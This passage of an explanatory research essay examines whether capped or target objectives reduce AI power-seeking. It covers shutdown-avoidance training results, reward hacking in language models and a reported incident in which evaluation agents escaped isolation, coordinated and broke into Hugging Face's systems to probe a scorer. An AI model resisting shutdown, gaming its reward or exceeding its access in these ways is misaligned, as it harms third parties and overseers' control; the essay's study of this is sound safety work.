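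The method removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning would create, so a model could still get long-term aims from another part of its training. A short horizon in training also doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour. Language models, for example, learn to predict one word at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs.

MONA gives up work whose value the overseer can't see in advance. In a 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo made a move that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that training with MONA would make such a move difficult, perhaps impossible, to learn. But an AI trained this way can still outperform people. If the approval correctly forecasts how well an expert would do after each action, the AI does at least as well as the expert, because it can choose the action with the best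 forecast at every step. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think better monitoring is enough.

### Leaving one route out of the score

A designer who wants an AI to plan far ahead could instead leave out the benefits it gains by one particular route. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by manipulating it. A person's political beliefs are an example. Their agent scores each action by asking:

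What reward would this action bring if the delicate part behaved as it would have under a default action?

In their simplest example, a robot is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point, because the ice cream has mostly melted by the time the robot arrives. The short route earns 10, but a person beside a river is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river to earn the 10 points.

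The person's position is the delicate part, and by default the person stays on the path. The new agent therefore evaluates every plan as if the person will still be there, even a plan that begins with a push. Under that assumption pushing gains nothing, so the agent takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent detects this and takes the short way.

This agent is indifferent to its own influence on the person, whereas an agent with an impact penalty would try to keep them where they are. The indifferent agent's score would also give it no reason to pull them out of the river.

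The same method could remove part of the pressure that an exact target creates. Suppose that 5 of the factory's variance of 9 comes from the machines and 4 comes from the workers' decisions, such as when to strike. An AI that has to make exactly 15 widgets can ordinarily gain up to 4 points by controlling the workers. If the designer treats their decisions as delicate, the AI scores every plan as if the workers will decide what they would have decided under ordinary management. It then gains nothing by controlling them, but can still gain up to 5 points by making the machines steadier.

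The AI could still gain by controlling anything the designer didn't list as delicate, such as the steel market. If the workers' health is listed as delicate, the AI ignores the widgets it would lose by making them ill, so it also loses a reason to keep them healthy. The method is safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that an AI with no incentive to influence it is unlikely to harm it by accident.

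Farquhar and colleagues simulated a case without stability, a website that recommends articles. Users clicked on articles that matched their interests, and became more interested in whatever topics they saw. An ordinary recommender gained by making users' tastes more predictable. Treating those tastes as delicate removed the incentive to manipulate users. This slowed the change in tastes without much loss of accuracy, and added less than 15 per cent to the training time. But tastes still drifted, and even random recommendations changed them somewhat.

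To score a plan for the factory, the method also requires the AI to estimate how the workers would have behaved under another plan. Beyond a single step, experiments can't determine this behavior without further assumptions. A designer can use a simulation or assume that the delicate part will stay as it is now, but a bad estimate could make the AI plan badly.

This method gives up any useful work that has to go through the delicate part. If a pupil's beliefs are treated as delicate, a tutoring AI gets no credit for improving them. A designer could treat only some beliefs as delicate, but would then have to say where teaching ends and manipulation begins, which is the sort of judgement the method was supposed to avoid.

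### Comparing only runs of the same length

Another proposal addresses one form of power, the ability to avoid shutdown. Its central idea is that an agent should have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens from the agent's start until its shutdown. Such an agent might prefer making 11 widgets before a shutdown on day 10 to making 10 widgets before a shutdown on the same day. It would have no preference between either of these and making 20 widgets before a shutdown on day 20.

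An agent that maximises a single utility function can't have these preferences. If it were indifferent between 10 widgets by day 10 and 20 widgets by day 20, an eleventh widget in the shorter run would make it prefer that run. The proposal therefore gives up the complete ranking of outcomes that Omohundro's argument relied on.

Suppose shutdown is equally likely on day 10 or day 20. The agent can raise the chance of day 20 to 90 per cent by giving up 2 widgets.

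| | Widgets if shutdown is on day 10 | Widgets if shutdown is on day 20 | Expected widgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't pay | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Pay to delay shutdown | 8 | 18 | 17 |

A widget maximiser spends resources because doing so makes a longer run more likely. The other agent compares the options separately for each shutdown date, and spending the resources is worse for both dates. The definition compares only known trajectories, so this argument also assumes that the agent rejects a gamble that is worse at every trajectory length. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* presents it as plausible that such an agent wouldn't spend resources to change when it is shut down.

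In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) train an agent like this by reducing its reward when it keeps choosing the same run length. In a simplified version, the agent gets up to 1 point for how well it does given the run's length, and each earlier run of that length cuts the reward by 10 per cent. Ten perfect runs of the same length earn about 6.5 points, while five short and five long ones earn about 8.2. If the agent can't remember which lengths it has already chosen, its best strategy is to pick short or long at random with equal probability, then do as well as it can in that run.

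Its success is measured by usefulness, which is how well the agent pursues its goal given the length of the run, and neutrality, which is how evenly it chooses between run lengths. Thornley and colleagues found that simple agents in small grid worlds learned to be both useful and neutral. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains that these agents collected coins and could press buttons that delayed their shutdown. It also reports that later agents trained with neural networks came close to the best possible scores on both measures.

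Those later agents come from Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. They were 11 or 18 per cent more useful than agents with a more conventional reward, depending on the learning algorithm, so in these grids the method had no cost in performance. Cullen and colleagues also trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which became almost as useful as possible. They then gave the models a kind of choice that wasn't in their training, where a model could pay to influence when its shutdown happened. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* gives these results:

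| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Share of prompts where this was the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

The second row looks close to a solution, but the first doesn't. An agent with the intended preferences should never pay, and a 30 per cent chance of the wrong choice each time would soon add up over repeated opportunities, as it would with the risk-averse models. The models may have paid because the training taught them to choose more randomly in general, even when one option was plainly worse, but we can't tell from these averages.

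Even a perfectly neutral agent doesn't always accept shutdown. If it could delay shutdown without giving up anything it values, it would do so about half the time, because its training rewards choosing evenly between shorter and longer runs. The proposal removes the agent's reason to sacrifice something for a delay, so people still have to make sure that delaying shutdown requires a sacrifice.

The agent also still has its reasons to seek other kinds of power. In the 10-step example, control earns 30 points in a 20-step run, compared with 20 for ordinary work, so an agent that compares only 20-step runs still prefers control. It should be easier to stop than a maximiser, since it won't use resources to protect itself, but people would have to notice the takeover while they could still press the button. If its objective counts widgets made after its own shutdown, it might also build a helper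 to continue the work, and the helper might resist shutdown.

The proposal allows more long-term work than a short horizon does, because the agent can plan for every step of a long run. But if a breakdown counts as a shutdown, the agent has no reason to spend resources on maintaining itself during a long project, so a person or another system would have to keep it running.

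## What have experiments with trained agents and language models found?

To test whether the form of an objective creates pressure to seek control, researchers would have to train the same agent in the same environment several times, changing only the form of the objective, and measure how much control each version gained. The environment would need some randomness, because an agent with an exact production target has no reason to steady a factory whose output never varies. Taking control would also have to be risky, since an agent with nothing to lose will do it for even a tiny gain.

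The widget factory example gives definite predictions for such a test. Suppose again that ordinary output averages 15 with a standard deviation of 3, that a failed takeover leaves the factory making nothing, and that the agent can improve on ordinary work only through a takeover.

| Objective | Chance of success needed | Should it try at 80%? |
|---|---|---|
| As many widgets as possible | one in 67 million | Yes |
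| Between 12 and 18, all-or-nothing | 68% | Yes |
| As many as possible, but none count after 15 | 92% | No |
| Exactly 15, with a squared penalty | 96% | No |

Suppose all four agents attempted a takeover at 80 per cent, or none did. Then either the form of the objective matters less than the calculations suggest, or the agents hadn't learned to pursue their objectives well. Experimenters could test the second possibility by checking how well the agents did ordinary work.

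Experiments would also need to distinguish control from other ways of securing a result. In an example from *The Veto Variable*, a program playing Tetris paused the game forever rather than lose. This made the result certain but gave the program no power over anyone.

Some experiments described earlier meet part of this standard. Rhinehart and colleagues varied the reward, but their agent risked nothing by stopping the particles. The tests of MONA and of same-length rewards measured forms of control, but they varied how training treats time and did not compare maximising a quantity with hitting a target. The tests of risk-aversion training used written choices.

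### Does behaviour follow the reward?

Subtle changes in a reward can change how a trained agent behaves. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) describes training transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on information-gathering tasks. Models rewarded for the final outcome behaved most like an ideal planner that considers the whole task, and models rewarded for the benefit of each single step behaved most like a planner that looks one step ahead. As the reward gave more credit for later steps, the models' behaviour shifted from one-step planning towards whole-task planning. The study doesn't measure power, but researchers could use the same method to do so, by working out what an ideal agent would do under each objective and checking which one the trained agent resembles.

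*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) comes closer to the widget test. Its agents have needs that grow back after being satisfied, so their rewards are homeostatic and bounded. They act in a small grid world where they must get through a locked door. Some can also tamper with their reward, at a penalty that varies across the experiment. The paper compares how often agents tamper late in training with how often a random agent would, and calculates the penalty above which the best policy on a small grid would stop tampering. The experiment measures an agent's control over its own reward rather than over others, but replacing the tampering action with a risky takeover would give much of the test described above.

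The same paper shows why such experiments need control groups. Agents whose needs grew back took a median of 311,832 steps to solve the task for the first time, compared with 283,424 for agents whose needs never returned, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The agents whose needs grew back had seemed to learn faster mainly because of extra rewards that the designers had attached to intermediate steps.

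### Rewards with a ceiling or a band

Several experiments have changed the form of the reward to stop language models from exploiting its errors. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, with the raw score from a reward model and with various reshaped versions of it. Their preferred version compares a response's score, r, with the score of a reference response:

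shaped reward = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r − reference score)))

The shaped reward is 0.5 when a response scores the same as the reference, and it never exceeds 1. A response that beats the reference by 5 points gets 0.993, and one that beats it by 10 gets 0.99995, so the second 5 points add only about 0.007.

With the raw score, the measured reward kept rising while the responses got much worse. Another language model compared the trained model's responses with those of the model it had started from. After one pass through the training data, the model trained on the raw score won only 0.1 per cent of these comparisons, after an adjustment for length, while the one trained on the shaped reward won 71 per cent.

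Limiting the reward didn't always work. When Fu and colleagues cut off rewards more than one standard deviation from the running average, the model won none of the comparisons. One likely reason is that this ceiling rises with the average as the model finds higher-scoring responses. Fixed ceilings did reduce exploitation, and lower ones reduced it more.

The shaped reward doesn't change which response scores highest, because a higher raw score always gives a higher shaped one. It changes how much the model gains from extreme scores, which matters when a KL penalty offsets that gain. It also makes training more stable, because very large rewards make it harder to train the critic, the part of some algorithms that predicts future reward. The shaped reward helped less with an algorithm that has no critic, so some of the improvement probably has little to do with incentives.

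A reward for staying within a band is closer to an exact target. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, studied requests with a demand a computer can check, such as including exactly five numbers in the answer. One model gave a good explanation without this demand, but when it was added, the model replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passes the check.

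Training a model only to pass such checks encourages answers like this. Yoon and colleagues therefore also measured how likely the original model would be to give the response if it saw only the request. When they rewarded ever higher likelihood, the model repeated phrases, which are very predictable. So they gave a small bonus for likelihoods within a band and no reward at all above it. The bottom of the band was the likelihood of the original model's own answer to the request with the demand, and the top was the likelihood of its answer without the demand. The table gives averages for five model set-ups.

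| | Demands met | Quality of response (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27% | 4.5 |
| Reward for meeting demands only | 45% | 3.0 |
| The same reward with the likelihood band | 35% | 4.6 |

The band preserved quality but lost more than half of the improvement in meeting demands. This is evidence that keeping a variable within a band can work better than maximising it. But it hardly tests Armstrong's argument, which is about variables that outside events disturb. A language model produces its own words, so it can stay within the band without controlling anything else.

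Whether an agent can reach its target may also affect how it behaves. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) uses a simple model of a satisficer that values each action like this:

value = share of past trials × (average result − target)

Suppose the target is 15 widgets and the agent has two methods that both average 10. If it has used one method 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, their values are 0.8 × (−5) = −4 and 0.2 × (−5) = −1, so it tries the less familiar one. If the more familiar method averaged 16 instead, its value would be 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and the agent would keep using it. An agent like this stops trying alternatives once an ordinary method is good enough. With a target of 10,000 widgets, it would keep trying unfamiliar methods, some of which might be dangerous.

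Other common remedies don't cap the reward. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), language models acted in text versions of grid worlds where the visible reward omits a hidden safety goal. The models exploited the visible reward even without further training, and reinforcement learning widened the gap between the visible reward and performance on the hidden goal. Prompting the models to explore, encouraging more varied actions and giving more precise credit for each step didn't solve the problem.

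### Set points that language models overshot

A bounded objective doesn't guarantee bounded behaviour. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave four simple tasks to Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small language models from 2024. Each model attempted each task 10 times, with 100 steps per attempt. At every step, the model received the current values and a reward as text. For tasks with set points, the reward correctly fell when a variable was too high or too low.

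| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep one variable near its set point despite random changes | Both models mostly succeeded |
| Keep two independent variables near their set points | Both often pushed one variable far too high, and sometimes neglected the other |
| Divide a limited amount between two goals, each with diminishing returns | Both often gave everything to one goal |
| Harvest a food supply that regrows | One model took too little and the other too much, though without exhausting the supply |

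In one attempt at the second task, GPT-4o mini had pushed one variable about 300 units above its set point by step 30. It then added 15 units, then 20, then 25, and by the end was adding more than 300 at a time. The variable finished about 11,000 units too high, although the random changes were only a few units per step. In another attempt, the model managed both variables for about 40 steps before it began to push one steadily upwards.

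In the third task, Claude 3.5 Haiku first divided 10 units fairly evenly between the two goals at each step. From step 11 on, it gave all 10 to the first goal, and it finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. An explicit hint to balance the goals helped considerably, but GPT-4o mini still ended up serving only one goal in at least one attempt.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose call the failures systematic, but some attempts succeeded to the end, and their paper gives no failure rates. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, argue that individual logs are more informative than averages. The failures start at different steps, and a model may favour one goal in one attempt and the other goal in the next, so an average can make the two look balanced. That is a good reason not to average the logs, but the researchers could still have counted the failed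 attempts. Even then, 10 attempts are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely. If five failed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 19 and 81 per cent.

Unlike Armstrong's AI, which gains by seeking control, these models lowered their own rewards by overshooting. They also saw the rewards only in the text and were not trained on them. The experiment therefore shows that a model can fail to follow a bounded objective described to it, but it is much weaker evidence about a model trained on such an objective. The tasks also offered no way to gain control over anyone, and newer models may do better.

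Pihlakas and colleagues suggest several explanations. A model may copy its own recent actions instead of following the original instructions. It may fall back on maximising when confused. It may also have learned from rewards that add goals together, so that more of one makes up for neglecting another. Long, repetitive tasks might also push its internal activity into an unusual state.

The abstract of a later version of *BioBlue* hypothesises that the failures come from models copying their own past actions, but does not explain why they occur only with several goals. Copying would explain why the models seldom recovered after going wrong. Researchers could test this by hiding a model's past actions while still showing it the current values. If the overshooting stopped, there would be less reason to think the models have an underlying tendency to maximise.

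### Scoring power

MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games that Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023, was an early attempt to score power-seeking. According to a 2025 follow-up, *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, its power score adds up an agent's physical energy, money, influence on other people's well-being and social influence over the course of a game. The benchmark also records game points, so researchers can compare an agent's success with its power.

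As Tarsney's work suggests, adding up different kinds of power requires judging how much each is worth. An agent can also score highly without taking control from anyone, since a surgeon and a warlord can both greatly affect other people's well-being. The follow-up tests a way to steer agents while they play 10 of the games, and measures both power-seeking and ethical violations. It doesn't isolate the effect of giving the agent a maximum, a target or a range.

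*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) compared how language models trained in different ways pursue instrumental goals. Differences between such models are hard to attribute to their objectives, because the models may also differ in their data, their size and how long they reason before answering. A model's training objective also may not be the goal it learned.

The wording of the prompt can matter more than the training method. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) tested versions of Qwen3 on InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 written scenarios about behaviors such as avoiding shutdown, hacking and deceiving people. Each prompt was given one of two short endings. One encouraged the model to finish its task without interruption and keep control of the resources it needed, while the other told it to be transparent and accept being overridden.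 GPT-5.2 judged whether each answer proposed or endorsed an instrumental strategy such as evading monitoring.

| Version of Qwen3 | Encouraging ending | Discouraging ending |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, no instruction training | 66% | 24% |
| 4B, trained to follow instructions | 72% | 4% |
| 4B, trained to reason at length | 82% | 10% |
| 30B, no instruction training | 60% | 25% |
| 30B, trained to follow instructions | 82% | 3% |
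| 30B, trained to reason at length | 73% | 4% |

The models without instruction training had the lowest rates with the encouraging ending and the highest with the discouraging one. A researcher could conclude that instruction training makes models either more or less inclined to seek power, depending on which ending they used. With the encouraging ending, training a model to reason at length also raised the rate at some model sizes and lowered it at others. But those differences come to only six or seven answers, and Hoscilowicz warns against reading much into small changes.

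The large differences between the two endings mostly reflect how well the models follow instructions. The encouraging ending roughly asks for instrumental behaviour, so a model that follows it will tend to get a high score for that behaviour. The test scores what models write, so a model can get a high score without taking any action.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, where an agent has to exploit a particular software weakness and retrieve a hidden "flag" as proof. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

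OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to share messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake. They worked out how to produce the flags anyway, but believed that the scorer would reject a flag if an agent hadn't used the intended weakness. The agents were trying to get around this check, which OpenAI hadn't implemented. METR concluded that they seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

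The incident fits some of the earlier arguments. Retrieving a flag is a limited task, but an agent that can't complete it by ordinary means loses little by trying something drastic. The agents also resembled Bostrom's paperclip-counting AI, because they could already produce the flags and were trying to become more certain that these would count.

However, we can't tell from this incident whether the form of the objective caused the attack. METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, so we don't know what goals the agents had learned. Some of them risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which is hard to explain if each agent cared only about its own score. They also wrote in their reasoning that they wanted to help their peers.

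There was also no comparison group of similar agents with a different kind of objective. The impossible tasks, the login details that the agents found online and the chance to communicate could all have contributed to the agents' behaviour. The 700 participants are not 700 independent pieces of evidence, because the agents shared methods and gave one another work. Over 90 per cent of those already active on the message board joined in, so a few early decisions may have strongly influenced the rest.

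METR couldn't rerun the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models and analyse their training data.

Investigators who could run the model could try to isolate the cause of the break-in attempts by changing one condition at a time. Collecting more incidents won't isolate it if each involves a different model, task and set of tools. For example, investigators could tell half the agents exactly how the scorer worked. If those agents stopped trying to break into other systems while the rest continued, uncertainty about the score would be a likely cause. To test whether the form of the objective matters, they would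 also have to train copies of the model with different kinds of reward.
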